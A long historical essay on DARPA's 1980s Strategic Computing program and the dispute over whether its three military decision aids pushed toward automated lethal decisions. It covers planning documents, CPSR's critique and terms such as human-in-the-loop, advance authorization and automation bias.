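# Whether 1980s military decision aids pushed toward automated lethal decisions

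## The three military programs and the dispute over them

From 1983 to 1993, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for long-range technical research, ran a research program called Strategic Computing. The program paid universities and companies to develop "machine intelligence", the agency's term for computers that could interpret camera images, understand speech and reason about a situation as a trained specialist does. Three military projects were meant to demonstrate the technology: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for combat pilots, and a system to help a naval commander run a battle. Critics within computer science soon charged that the program would hand decisions about the use of force to machines. DARPA and its supporters answered that the machines would help people decide.

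### Origin and budget

DARPA's founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (28 October 1983), estimated a cost of about $600 million for the first five years but gave yearly figures only for the first three: $50 million, $95 million and $150 million. The military projects were to receive $48 million of this $295 million total, roughly a sixth. More than half was for chips, computer designs and general-purpose software, and most of the rest was for networks, research machines and other shared facilities. The final bill was larger. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished, put the extra spending on computer research over the decade at $1 billion.

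Roland and Shiman trace the program to two officials. Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, imagined a pyramid of technologies with chip-making facilities at the bottom and machine intelligence at the top. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, tied Kahn's idea to the Reagan administration's military buildup and to worries in Congress about Japan, whose Fifth Generation program had similar goals. Cooper also wanted applications that a politician could picture. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, descriptions of the three projects became the centerpiece of the report that sold the program to Congress, and Cooper meant to use them to steer the research as well. Beusmans and Wieckert, in *Computing, research, and war* (1989), saw this as a change, because the military had paid for most American research on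 artificial intelligence since around 1960 but had not previously tied it to particular products.

So the three projects were engineering goals and sales material at the same time, which is worth remembering whenever either side quotes the plan.

### What DARPA proposed to build

The Army's autonomous land vehicle was to drive itself across country, for instance on a scouting trip of up to 50 kilometers, using cameras and a stored map. The Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force, was to monitor the aircraft and its surroundings, take over routine chores, and advise the pilot by voice and pictures. The Navy's battle management system was to assess the situation around a carrier battle group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts), propose and compare courses of action, and help carry out the one the commander chose.

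DARPA used "autonomous" broadly, for any robotic device that could sense its surroundings, make plans and start actions, which included an unarmed scout. Time's *Over Hill, over Dale* described the early land vehicle as a 15,000-pound machine that steered by a television camera linked to an on-board computer and had trouble telling shadows from logs. The article also reported that DARPA and the manufacturer, Martin Marietta, said the vehicle could develop into a tank, a reconnaissance vehicle or a supply carrier.

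All three projects depended on *expert systems*, programs that reason with if-then rules taken from human specialists. An invented rule for a warship might run:

> IF an aircraft is flying toward the ship, AND it does not answer the signal asking for a friendly identity code, AND it is outside the commercial air lanes, THEN label it hostile.

The program checks the three conditions against the incoming data. When all three hold, the rule "fires" and the program records the conclusion. That conclusion may satisfy a condition in another rule, perhaps one about which missile to recommend. An officer who asks why the program classified the aircraft as hostile can see the rule and the facts that triggered it.

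DARPA thought this openness would make military computers easier to correct. It gave the example of a radar used in a recent war that was supposed to track any aircraft through any maneuver. The enemy, who owned the same radar, sent aircraft over the horizon in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all. Programmers in the homeland had to write a fix and have it flown to the radar sites, which took several days. DARPA said people could change an expert system's rules quickly as enemy tactics changed.

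The plan called for systems far larger than those then in use, which held about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA estimated that the land vehicle would need 6,500 rules firing at 7,000 a second for navigation alone, and that the battle management system would need about 20,000 rules. More rules would not fix every weakness. An airliner that has strayed from its lane with a broken transponder meets all three conditions of the invented rule above, so the program will label it hostile unless somebody has foreseen the case and written a rule for it.

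### The charge and the defense

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, writing for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, argued that the plan would extend the computer's role to "automation of military decision making", including the control of strategic weapons. They thought this extremely dangerous because computers lack the common sense needed to handle unforeseen events. Their assessment appeared in the *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, and *Computers and People* reprinted it in 1985.

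Cooper gave the official defense to the House Armed Services Committee in early 1984, testifying that the new machines would "aid humans in controlling" complex military systems and free a commander and staff to think about the larger strategic issues. Newman (1984) transcribed the trade-press report of the hearing in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*. Lemmons (1985), the editor of the computer magazine *BYTE*, offered a more philosophical defense in *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility*. Lemmons wrote that "People decide" and argued that whoever deploys a weapon answers for everything it does.

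Computer scientists disagreed about the program. Mark Stefik's *Strategic computing at DARPA*, which appeared in the same journal a few months after the critics' assessment, called it ambitious, perhaps overscheduled, "but basically sound". Jon Jacky was much more critical in a 1987 book chapter. Jacky's later *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* summarized the chapter as a report on the "blustering responses" of the program's advocates in the Defense Department and the evasions of its apologists among computer scientists. According to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, some academic opponents doubted that the technology would ever work, and others feared armies of autonomous robots. Ornstein and colleagues in effect combined these worries, fearing that the armed forces would rely on machines that did not work well enough. News magazines were covering the question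 by August 1985, when Kittle (1985), in *Will Computers Fight The Battles of the Future?*, asked whether machines would "supplant military commanders".

The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposal for a space-based defense against nuclear missiles, was a separate program that its opponents called Star Wars. It raised the same issue more starkly, because a defense that has to hit missiles shortly after launch leaves hardly any time to consult anyone. Critics drew on both programs, which complicated the dispute because evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

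### Terms, with one example

Much of the dispute was about words. Suppose a warship's radar detects an aircraft 60 kilometers away, and the ship's computer applies its rules and labels the aircraft hostile.

If the computer only displays the label, the reasons for it and perhaps a list of responses, it is a *decision aid*, a system that gives a person information, options or recommendations and leaves the choice to them. The captain can fire, radio a warning, turn away or wait.

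If the computer is connected to the missile launcher with a *human in the loop*, it cannot launch until a person approves, say by turning a key. With a *human on the loop*, it launches at the end of a countdown unless a supervising person stops it. The software and the screen may be identical, but if the officer does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or injury, a missile leaves the ship only under the countdown.

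Which action the person controls also matters. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre applies the phrase "in the loop" to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of missile attack to be false. Petrov controlled a report to his superiors, several steps short of a launch.

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ship's defenses become autonomous weapons if the captain switches them to automatic and they fire at whatever the computer labels hostile. The countdown arrangement also fits the definition, even with a supervisor, because the missile launches without human action. Lemmons disliked the term and thought an unmanned tank no more autonomous than a concealed pit of sharpened stakes. That seems right as a point about responsibility, but the ship's computer, unlike the pit, applies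 a test for who counts as an enemy, and the test can be wrong.

*Advance authorization* is permission given before an event for a machine to act by itself when stated conditions arise. For example, a captain might order at dawn that the computer may fire without further approval if three or more aircraft with the hostile label come within 30 kilometers at once. This goes further than ordinary *rules of engagement*, which state when and against whom a crew may use force, because a crew must still apply those rules to each case. If the computer then shoots down aircraft that arrive at noon, the captain has chosen the conditions, but nobody has looked at those aircraft. Defenders of the program could therefore truthfully say that a human made the decision, and critics that a machine did.

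*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on a machine to raise the alarm, instead of checking the evidence. An officer might see the label "hostile" and turn the firing key without reading the altitude display, which would have suggested an airliner. Or the computer might show no label, and the officer might miss a real attacker. Both errors can happen without any change to the ship's firing system, and the log would still record that a human was in charge throughout.

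### Three claims inside the charge

A lethal decision here means a decision to use deadly force against a particular target. The charge that Strategic Computing pushed toward automating such decisions contains three claims, and people on both sides of the dispute shifted between them.

One claim in the dispute is that DARPA's planners intended machines to make lethal decisions. Ornstein and colleagues came close to making it when they wrote that the plan promoted the replacement of the human element by machines, largely if not totally. Cooper's testimony addressed the same question but did not give a clear-cut answer. Pentagon officials also told Congress that people and computers would be "collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems", which does not establish who would make the final decision. The evidence on intent is limited, and consists of the planning documents, the testimony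 and the instructions to contractors. Roland and Shiman never got the free access to DARPA's records that the agency had promised them, and they found better papers in the garages, attics and basements of former employees. They also found that veterans of the program disagreed about what its goals had been. A sentence in the 1983 plan is good evidence of what DARPA would say in public to win support, but weaker evidence of what any given manager wanted.

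A claim about design holds that the systems, as DARPA specified them and contractors built them, allowed a machine to carry an attack through without a person's approval at the time, whatever anyone wanted. The relevant evidence is in the specifications and prototypes, which can show whether a person must act between the recommendation and the weapon's firing, and whether an operator can switch that step off. On the imaginary warship, a decision aid and an autonomous weapon may differ by one cable and one setting. A prototype that only gave advice therefore counts against the claim for that prototype, but is less reassuring about what others might later build from the same software. DARPA wanted its software to be reused, and expected much of the work on naval battle management to serve Army commanders and missile defense as well.

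Another claim is that decision aids would lead to automated lethal decisions in practice, even if nobody intended it and every design required human approval. Attacks might come too fast for considered judgment, so that people approve by reflex or commanders authorize the machine in advance. Even with enough time, people might approve because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Calculations of decision time show how many minutes or seconds a crew would have. Experiments can measure how often people accept bad advice from a machine, and accidents with deployed systems show whether trained crews do the same under pressure. Later policy and practice show whether armed forces insisted on human approval once they could do without it.

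Most of the evidence about how decision aids were used in practice has to come from systems other than DARPA's three, because the program ended without the machine intelligence it had promised. None of this evidence is conclusive alone. Laboratory studies use volunteers who, unlike a crew under threat, do not expect to be hit. Accident investigations cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often the same arrangement worked.

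Any of the three claims can be true without the others. Cooper may have been sincere before Congress even if the critics were right about what would happen aboard ships and in cockpits. Equally, some planners may have wanted weapons that chose their own targets but never got a machine good enough to try. An official assurance that people will decide is evidence of intent and, if engineers build it into the hardware, of design. Whether the person with the key actually decides anything depends on how people behave, which no plan written in 1983 could settle.

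## The argument that decision aids would displace human judgment, and the replies

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), the group behind the best-known criticism of Strategic Computing, began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group at a Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto. Its members worried about nuclear war and the computers inside nuclear weapons systems. According to Roland and Shiman, the group incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, and for several years it dealt with almost nothing but nuclear war. Its argument about decision aids reflects that origin. The most alarming examples are nuclear, although DARPA's own three projects were for scouting, flying and fleet defense.

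### The 1985 argument, step by step

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman made the argument in about four pages, which *Computers and People* reprinted in full. They did not number their premises, but the steps are easy to separate:

1. Weapons are growing more powerful, so a mistake can do more damage than ever before.
2. Planning is moving further from execution, in time and in distance, so commanders depend on large, indirect systems for command and communication.
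3. The pace of war is rising, so a miscalculation can spread before anyone can contain it.
4. Speed pushes armed forces to rely on computers for decisions as well as for information.
5. Computers lack the common sense that unforeseen events demand, whether or not they use artificial intelligence.
6. War is full of unforeseen events, and these pose the gravest danger.
7. Reliance on computers will therefore fail where failure costs most.

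DARPA itself had supplied much of this argument. In Ornstein and colleagues' paraphrase, the agency reasoned that faster battles push commanders toward computers, but existing computers cannot handle surprise, so commanders fall back on people. Because people cannot cope unaided either, the agency concluded that the country needs far better computers. Whether or not they quoted the plan fairly, the critics accepted all of this reasoning except the conclusion. They wrote that DARPA was hoping for reliable decision-making in circumstances where there might be "no way to achieve it", with computers or with humans.

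They objected to relying on automated decisions in critical situations, which they thought would give policymakers and the public a false sense of security about an ultimately political problem. This position was narrower than its reputation suggests. They said they did not object to the underlying research or to military projects as such, and they called artificial intelligence a powerful and important technology.

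### Replacement, deference and lost time

The 1985 article does not distinguish between several ways a person can lose a decision to a machine. One is replacement, where the machine takes a step that a person used to take, as when someone connects the warship's computer to its missile launcher and removes the key. Another is deference, a form of automation bias, where the officer still has the key but turns it because of the label "hostile". The officer can also run out of time, and so have the authority to refuse and good reasons for refusing, but no chance to act on them.

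Ornstein and colleagues explicitly warn that automated military decision making would replace human judgment. They also argue that people could lose the time they need to exercise that judgment, but they base this almost entirely on nuclear weapons. They write that two countries could destroy each other in under an hour, and that people had caught false missile warnings because there had so far always been time to intervene. The article doesn't estimate how much time a pilot or a fleet commander would have.

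The article only implies that people would defer to decision aids. It describes how researchers' language misleads outsiders. When builders fail to make a program "reason" or "understand", they tend to redefine the word to fit what the program does, and outsiders take the word literally. But the outsiders in this account are policymakers, who decide what to buy. The article contains no example of an officer accepting a bad recommendation from a screen. If anything, the false warnings are evidence against deference, because in those cases people doubted the machine and were right.

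DARPA described the Pilot's Associate and the battle management system mainly as advisers. To the extent that they stayed advisers, they could displace human judgment only if people deferred to them or lost the time to judge for themselves. This leaves a gap in the critics' argument, because they mainly emphasized a different mechanism that applied least to these two of the three projects.

Tom Athanasiou came closer to describing deference to computers in *Mind Games*, a mid-1980s essay that libcom posted online in 2010. The essay discusses MYCIN, an expert system on infectious diseases. Doctors had resisted it, so its designers had the program use the phrase "you taught me" whenever it drew on its stored rules. Athanasiou reported that a system for managing tank warfare in Europe used the same phrase. Such wording could lead users to treat the machine's conclusions as their own. The essay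 also describes a bank customer who gives up after hearing that "the computer can't do it," although a person chose the policy that the computer applies.

The essay also contains evidence that officers would not readily defer to machines. It quotes Gary Martins, a specialist in military artificial intelligence, who warned in 1983 that machines that seemed to threaten commanders' autonomy "cannot expect easy acceptance". Athanasiou expected resistance mostly from the middle ranks and enthusiasm from senior planners, who shared the engineers' faith that machines could become nearly perfect. If that is right, the officers most inclined to distrust a decision aid would be the ones under orders to use it. Athanasiou gave no measure of how strong either feeling was. A phrase that designers adopt to overcome distrust is evidence of what they wanted, but users may have responded differently.

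Jonathan Jacky and Gary Chapman helped broaden the dispute. Jacky's June 1985 article in *The Atlantic* argued that software would be a serious problem for missile defense and explained artificial intelligence and software reliability to general readers. Chapman and David Bellin then edited *Computers in Battle* (1987), in which Jacky wrote on Strategic Computing, Chapman on the new generation of high-technology weapons and Athanasiou on artificial intelligence as military technology. Other chapters covered nuclear warning, missile defense and the limits of confidence in weapons software. In *Re: Computer enhancements of warfare*, Jacky (1989) recommended the book to an internet discussion group, calling it thoroughly researched and also "quite partisan". The range of subjects helped the critics' case in one respect, because a human who is supposed to control a weapon needs some basis for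 knowing when to believe its software, whether or not DARPA's program succeeds.

### The reply that overloaded people already decide badly

DARPA's supporters could answer the premise about pace by pointing out that the human judgment the critics wanted to protect was often poor. In its plan, the agency said pilots were "regularly overwhelmed" by the data on which they had to base life-or-death decisions. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, gave another example in *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984). In an appendix on electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving enemy radars and radios, Robert Everett and James Croke cited an estimate that as many as 5,000 signals a second might turn on or off within one part of the radio spectrum, more than a staff of any size could sort by hand.

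This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks unaided people cope well. But Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had written that there might be no reliable way to decide under such conditions, and they wanted the superpowers to get out of those conditions. Whether that was realistic in 1985 is a political question, and a pilot facing an incoming missile has to act before it is settled.

The strength of the overload argument also depends on what happens if nobody acts. If a crew takes too long to jam a radar, the aircraft may be lost, while choosing the wrong frequency does limited harm. But when a confused person has to decide whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft or respond to a reported nuclear attack, waiting may be best. Overload is therefore a much better argument for automating jamming than for automating these decisions, but DARPA's supporters tended to apply it to military decisions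 in general.

Critics also replied that the armed forces had partly created the pace of war themselves. Ornstein and colleagues remarked that the problems came in part from the same kind of technology that DARPA now proposed as the solution. Pentagon officials gave the critics some support by telling Congress that the future would bring "wars by computer", which the side with the better technology would win. Newman, who transcribed the report of that testimony, asked which opponent the officials had in mind, given how backward Soviet computing was, and concluded that the United States was leading the way into another round of the arms race. If each side buys decision aids to act before the other, the faster pace may cancel out the time the aids save.

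### Common sense and the price of a rule

Ornstein and colleagues illustrated the premise about common sense with the example of giving a friend directions to your house. You do not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tires, because you assume the friend will know what to do. Almost any piece of knowledge might matter on the way, and neither of you can predict which. An expert system has only the rules somebody thought to write. The critics concluded that the expert systems of the time had less common sense than a small child.

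Supporters of the program answered that the new machines would adapt better to unexpected events. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, told Congress in 1984 that existing military computers had "inflexible program logic" and could do little to adapt to unexpected enemy actions. Strategic Computing was supposed to fix this with "adaptive, intelligent computers". The critics agreed that existing computers had this defect but did not think artificial intelligence would fix it. In a longer version of their assessment, which Athanasiou quotes, they granted that such systems were more flexible than ordinary programs, but called the hope that they could therefore cope with uncertainty "understandable" but "wrong".

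The Defense Science Board treated the same difficulty as a matter of scale and expense. Its task force compared a typical laboratory demonstration with a life-or-death application:

| | Items in the database | Rules | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | 10,000 | 100 | 1 day |
| Life-or-death use | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 second |

Until recently, the task force said, expert systems had cost about $1,000 per rule, so the 10,000 rules would cost $10 million. The Pentagon could afford that. But the task force added, apparently with some irony, that collecting the rules involved "nothing more than a full rational understanding of the human behavior" to be imitated. This is close to the critics' point. Money could eventually buy common sense if it were just a very long list of rules, but not if nobody can say which rules belong on the list.

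Mark Stefik judged the research program "basically sound," which counts against the view that the money would produce nothing. His judgment does less to answer the premise about common sense, since a program can produce much faster computers and much larger expert systems that still fail in situations nobody wrote a rule for.

The critics, too, overstated their case. They said that "any computer system, however complex" had this limitation because nobody can write common sense down in advance. That is a strong objection to the hand-written rules DARPA was relying on, but it does not apply to a machine that acquires background knowledge in some other way.

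### Cooper's reply that aids free attention for judgment

Almost a year before the critics' article appeared in the *Communications of the ACM*, Cooper promised in testimony that computers would free commanders for strategic questions. That promise is a reply to the premise that speed forces commanders to rely on machines for decisions. In the account Newman transcribed, Cooper said that future computers would talk with commanders in ordinary language, take part in "military assessment" and perhaps predict the consequences of proposed actions. On this view, commanders would have more room to think because machines would handle the enormous flow of information.

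Everett was president of the MITRE Corporation and had played a key part in building SAGE, the computerized American air defense system of the 1950s. In a letter printed with the Defense Science Board report, he described a command system as a set of sensors feeding a *model*, a continuously updated record of where friendly and enemy forces are, what condition they are in and where they are going. The commander deals with the model and never directly with the sensors. Everett thought people do much the same in their own heads. Most messages that reach a command center are irrelevant or redundant, and many are wrong, so a commander who tried to read them all would be worse off.

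That supports Cooper, but it also shows how commanders could begin deferring to the machine before it recommends anything. If the software has matched a radar track to the wrong aircraft, the commander may reason carefully about strategy from a false picture. Everett acknowledged that people get into trouble when the model is inaccurate. Athanasiou drew a similar lesson from factories, where engineers who automated supposedly routine work found that it had required skills missing from the job description. A machinist, for example, would notice an odd casting and ease the pressure on the lathe. If sorting reports takes similar skill, giving the job to a computer removes some human judgment as well as drudgery.

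Cooper's reply also assumes that the armed forces would use the attention they saved for thinking, whereas Everett wanted them to use it to make crews smaller. Everett wrote that the goal in wartime should be to reduce the staff, not to help it, and that the Pilot's Associate would let one pilot do the job of a crew of two. There were sensible reasons for smaller crews, including weight, cost and the number of people exposed to danger. But a pilot with an electronic assistant instead of a second crew member may be no less busy than before, and no longer has another person who might say that the target looks wrong.

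In his testimony, Cooper plainly denied the charge of replacement, at least for commanders and their staffs. On lost time he made a prediction, which could be right in one service and wrong in another. He did not address deference. He also told Congress that the balance of military power might depend on applying "superintelligent computers" to the control of advanced weapons, which was unlikely to reassure anyone who already doubted that the machines would remain assistants. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR's personal distrust of Cooper came more from a heated exchange with two senators about missile defense than from this statement.

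### From reconnaissance vehicle to robot tank

The autonomous land vehicle raised a different worry because it had no crew to advise. Roland and Shiman report that CPSR asked whether the vehicle, nominally built for reconnaissance, would soon become a robot tank. The group also asked who would program the vehicle's rules of engagement, and what computer would recognize friendly troops in its gunsights or women and children in its path.

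This is an argument from gradual change. Engineers build an unarmed vehicle that can find its way across country, and the army adds a gun for self-defense. Later it adds missiles, because the vehicle is already where the enemy is. Each step is modest, and no one ever has to decide in general that machines may choose whom to kill. By the end, somebody has to write rules of engagement as software. Rules for soldiers can use a phrase such as "hostile intent" and leave the soldier to recognize it, but a programmer has to define hostile intent in terms of camera images, probably years before the vehicle meets anyone. That is advance authorization, and people outside the chain of command would supply much of its content.

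The path from scout to tank that CPSR described also appears in another appendix to the Defense Science Board report. Charles Herzfeld, Corwin Osborn and James Rosa wrote there that the logical course was to begin with a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross varied terrain, and then move on to harder jobs, including attacking targets. The reconnaissance vehicle might carry some weapons for self-defense. With more sophisticated weapons, such as anti-armor missiles, it would become an autonomous land attack vehicle, able to find, identify and attack targets. They also proposed aircraft that would do the same, loitering over the battlefield and attacking high-value targets independently. They presented this as an advantage because it would keep soldiers and expensive crewed aircraft away from enemy fire.

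The main text of the report is more cautious, saying that Strategic Computing "is a technology development plan, not a weapon plan" and that "computers are decision-aids, not weapons". Every appendix carried a notice that it did not necessarily reflect the views of the whole task force, whose members disagreed substantially about whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat. The appendix therefore shows that well-placed advisers had considered and recommended the step from scout to tank before the critics' article appeared in the *Communications of the ACM*, but it does not show what DARPA intended. Roland and Shiman add that uniformed officers, like CPSR, saw walking war machines in the program, but that the officers approved.

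The argument still has two gaps. First, an army has to pay for each step, and somebody can refuse at each one. Second, steering around a ditch is much easier than telling a soldier from a farmer, so success at steering gives little assurance that a computer could tell the two apart. The critics said computers could not make such distinctions. An army that agreed with them would not field the robot tank, so the argument works only if armies would field it anyway.

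### Why doubting the machines is different from fearing that people will trust them

Two members of the Defense Science Board task force, Everett and Frederick Brooks, had serious doubts about the program but supported continued research on computing. Brooks had led the development of software for IBM's System/360 computers and chaired the computer science department at the University of North Carolina. Both men wrote letters in the spring of 1984 that the Defense Science Board printed with its report.

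Everett doubted that artificial intelligence was the answer to every problem, or that a thousandfold increase in computing power would help much at that point, and thought the armed forces needed to understand their problems better. Everett was "troubled by the goal of replacing the most expert people" and thought it wiser to begin with the least expert and most numerous, while leaving in enough people to improvise. The idea that machines might solve problems their designers did not understand was, in Everett's view, "both unreasonable and dangerous" for the time being.

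Brooks agreed and was blunter. In a year of study, the task force had found only two or perhaps three expert systems in operational use. Brooks saw no credible way to get from existing machine vision to what the land vehicle required. Brooks also thought battle management was a poor choice of application because automation should proceed from the bottom up: "The mind of the commander should be the last target for replacement." Brooks did like the Pilot's Associate, and wanted a modest version in real aircraft as soon as possible so that pilots' experience could guide the rest of the work.

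Some of this could have come from CPSR, but the two men had different worries. Brooks feared that the program would waste money and, worse, a generation of bright young scientists on problems it was too early to work on. Neither man's letter contains an objection in principle to machines that act alone. Everett thought fully autonomous vehicles would be very useful in dangerous places. He suggested that the Pilot's Associate might be better conceived as part of a more autonomous aircraft, which would handle the details of its own operation as a well-trained horse does.

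The harm that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman described requires both that the machine fails and that people rely on it. If a battle management system gives bad advice and everyone knows it, officers will leave it switched off, and the loss is mostly money. If officers believe the bad advice, they may attack the wrong target. Brooks and Everett strongly support the claim that the machine would fail, but they say little about whether people would rely on it. A better machine would not necessarily remove the danger. One that is right 99 times in 100 may be more likely to catch its users off guard than one that is often wrong, because its good record gives them a reason to stop checking. Another objection does not depend on error. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR's members thought that autonomous weapons were evil partly because they were autonomous, and even a robot tank that never made a mistake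 would not satisfy them.

Brooks assumed that trust would follow performance. Brooks called it inconceivable that the techniques would mature on DARPA's schedule to the point where any sane person would accept a machine-generated battle plan. But in the appendix on electronic warfare in the same Defense Science Board report, Everett and Croke described a planning aid for jamming missions in which human intervention would have to be limited because it took too much time. They wrote that the staff would have to train the system because "it will have to be trusted". The system would plan jamming, not killing, and was also supposed to ask questions. Still, the shortage of time would make trust necessary regardless of how well the system performed.

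Many of Athanasiou's colleagues on the political left took comfort in the same doubts that Brooks expressed. The first reason Athanasiou gave for why liberal researchers in artificial intelligence had not rebelled against Strategic Computing was that many of them "don't really think this stuff will work anyway." Those doubts were a good reason not to worry only if the armed forces could be relied on to notice that the systems did not work.

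## What the planning documents said about who decides

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility feared that officers would trust untrustworthy machines. How much that matters depends on what the officers and the machines were each supposed to do, and DARPA's 1983 plan has no section on this. DARPA wrote at length about chip production, computer networks and the shortage of trained engineers, but mentioned authority over the use of force only in passing, when describing what the three military systems would do. Those descriptions do not always agree.

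The table divides each system's work into steps, using DARPA's worked example where it gave one. "Not stated" means DARPA did not, in the main text of the plan, assign the step to a person or a machine.

| Step | Land vehicle (reconnaissance example) | Pilot's Associate | Battle management system (carrier example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Machine | Machine monitors the aircraft; the rest is not stated | Not stated |
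| Interprets | Machine | Machine, on the pilot's behalf | Machine |
| Proposes | Machine proposes routes; the mission comes from outside | Machine supplies tactical knowledge; who proposes an attack is not stated | Machine |
| Evaluates | Machine, for routes | Not stated | Machine |
| Chooses | Machine, for routes | Pilot, for tactics and strategy; machine, for prearranged actions | Commander |
| Executes | Machine drives and reports | Machine, for chores and prearranged actions; the rest is not stated | Machine writes and sends out the plan; who carries it out is not stated |
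| Fires a weapon | No weapon in the example | Not stated | Not stated |

The last row is the most relevant to the charge. In describing these three systems, DARPA neither proposed that a machine should fire without approval nor promised that a person would approve each shot. It was less neutral elsewhere in the plan, mainly when discussing vehicles.

### Scouts and attack vehicles

In the introduction, DARPA suggested that the United States "might launch completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for long-range reconnaissance and attack missions, in place of simple guided missiles and remotely piloted craft. It called the possibilities "quite startling" and predicted that machines would perform complex tasks with little human intervention, "or even with complete autonomy".

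Whether such a vehicle is an autonomous weapon depends on who picks the target. DARPA counted the cruise missiles of the time as autonomous systems, although each flew itself to a place that people had chosen before launch. So an "autonomous" attack could still have a target that a person had selected.

DARPA's reference to "more adaptive, predatory forms of terminal homing" is harder to explain away. DARPA wrote that systems with such homing would need the kind of advances it expected from Strategic Computing. Terminal homing is the last part of a missile's flight, when it steers itself onto the target. DARPA did not define "predatory", which is not a technical term, but it most naturally describes a weapon that hunts for something to hit.

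DARPA also listed "weapons delivery" among four possible missions for autonomous land vehicles, along with deep reconnaissance, resupply and ammunition handling. In military usage, the phrase normally means using a weapon against a target. Here it probably doesn't mean carrying weapons to troops, since resupply and ammunition handling already cover that.

DARPA worked out only one mission in detail, which was reconnaissance. The vehicle would drive to a designated area, pick out "target objects" in its camera images and report what it found. The schedule for computer vision began with simple terrain in fiscal year 1986 and ended in 1992 with reconnaissance in a changing environment. It contained no milestone for choosing among targets or firing at them.

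But a scout that can recognize a target can do much of what an attack vehicle has to do. DARPA wanted the vision software to recognize targets and follow what was happening to them, at least well enough to judge the threat. It expected the same technology to be useful in "fire-and-forget weaponry", which needs no guidance from the crew after launch. Such a weapon does not necessarily choose its own target, because a gunner may lock it onto a particular tank before firing. If the gunner fires it toward an area and its software finds a tank there, the software has chosen the target. DARPA did not say which kind it had in mind.

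The plan's discussion of vehicles gives some support to the critics' claim about intent. DARPA proposed to build a scout, but it presented attack by uncrewed vehicles as one of the technology's attractions.

### "When prearranged"

DARPA gave the plan's clearest assurance in the cockpit section, where it described the Pilot's Associate as "not replacing but complementing the pilot", who could then concentrate on tactics and strategy.

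On the same page, though, DARPA wrote that even the simplest version would perform routine tasks and, "when prearranged", start actions on its own. In DARPA's example, a pilot could instruct the system beforehand to adjust the sensitivity of the controls if a wing was damaged, and the system would then do so without further approval. Few people would object to this form of advance authorization, because the pilot has chosen the condition and the response, the response is about flying the aircraft, and a pilot with a damaged wing is busy with other tasks.

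The same arrangement could also cover more serious actions. A pilot might tell the system to release decoys whenever it detects an approaching missile, or to fire back at whatever launched it. DARPA mentioned neither case and probably meant only minor tasks, since the surrounding text is about "routine overhead chores". But it set no limit on what a pilot could arrange in advance. The assurance that the machine would complement the pilot does not rule out either order, because a pilot who gives one in advance is still, in a sense, in command.

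DARPA also expected the stored knowledge to change. Experienced pilots would contribute tactics, intelligence staff would supply the latest information about the enemy, and "certain classes" of newly learned knowledge would pass automatically from one Pilot's Associate to another. This could help a new pilot on the first day of combat, but it could also leave a pilot who had trained the system flying the next day with rules from another aircraft. DARPA did not say whether the pilot would have to approve those rules first.

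In their appendix on the Pilot's Associate in the 1984 Defense Science Board report, Philip Shutler and William Shields gave the machine a somewhat larger role. They discussed Navy aircraft in which several operators were struggling with too much sensor data, and thought that artificial intelligence might sort the data and make some of the decisions for them. For low flight at night over hostile territory, they wanted computers to combine data from many sensors and make some decisions automatically. They added that no expert system yet demonstrated could do this, and that the technology would come too late for aircraft designed in the 1980s.

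### The carrier example

DARPA described battle management twice on one page. In one description, a general account of managing large organizations, it wrote that the system must alert the decision maker to a problem, generate options, evaluate them and "execute the preferred option". It did not say whose preference this was, so the sentence, read alone, could describe a machine that chooses an option and acts on it.

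The next paragraph makes that reading unlikely. DARPA wrote there that the system would develop a plan for "the option selected by the decision maker", send it to those concerned and report progress. In the carrier example, the commander selects the course of action. DARPA most likely used "system" loosely at first, to include the people. The plan supports DARPA's defenders on the formal question of who chooses.

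It is less clear how much choice the commander would have. If patrol aircraft reported four ships heading toward the carrier, the system, as DARPA described it, would first display the battle area, with enemy forces, friendly forces, the weather, the state of electronic warfare and the existing strike plan. It would then list the enemy's possible intentions, such as preparing to attack, shadowing the carrier or conducting an exercise, rank them by likelihood and explain the ranking. Next it would generate courses of action, such as striking at once, sending an aircraft for a closer look or moving away. A very fast simulation would forecast the result of each, and the system would explain which results were more attractive.

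The commander would choose only after that. The system would write the operation plan, send it out, compare events with the forecast and flag when the plan needed changing.

A commander could check some of this without the machine. The captains of the escorts know where their own ships are, the weather is visible, and the commander should know the rules of engagement. Identifying the four ships is harder. Someone could check the original reports, if the staff still includes people who read them, or fly out to look, if there is time. The reports might reach the system through software that reads text. DARPA's goal for that software was to retrieve relevant information with at least 95 percent accuracy, so ten of every 200 retrieved items could be wrong and the software would still meet it.

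Anyone assessing the enemy's intentions has to use judgment. DARPA's design helped by offering several ranked possibilities with reasons, which give a commander more to question than a single label does. However, judging the options on the screen is easier than noticing that a good one is missing. An experienced officer might notice the omission, but the display would not help.

The forecasts would be the hardest part to check. DARPA estimated that the whole system would need about ten billion computer instructions a second, and nobody on the bridge could repeat its simulation by hand. The crew could learn from an explanation which rules had produced a forecast, but not whether those rules described a real battle correctly.

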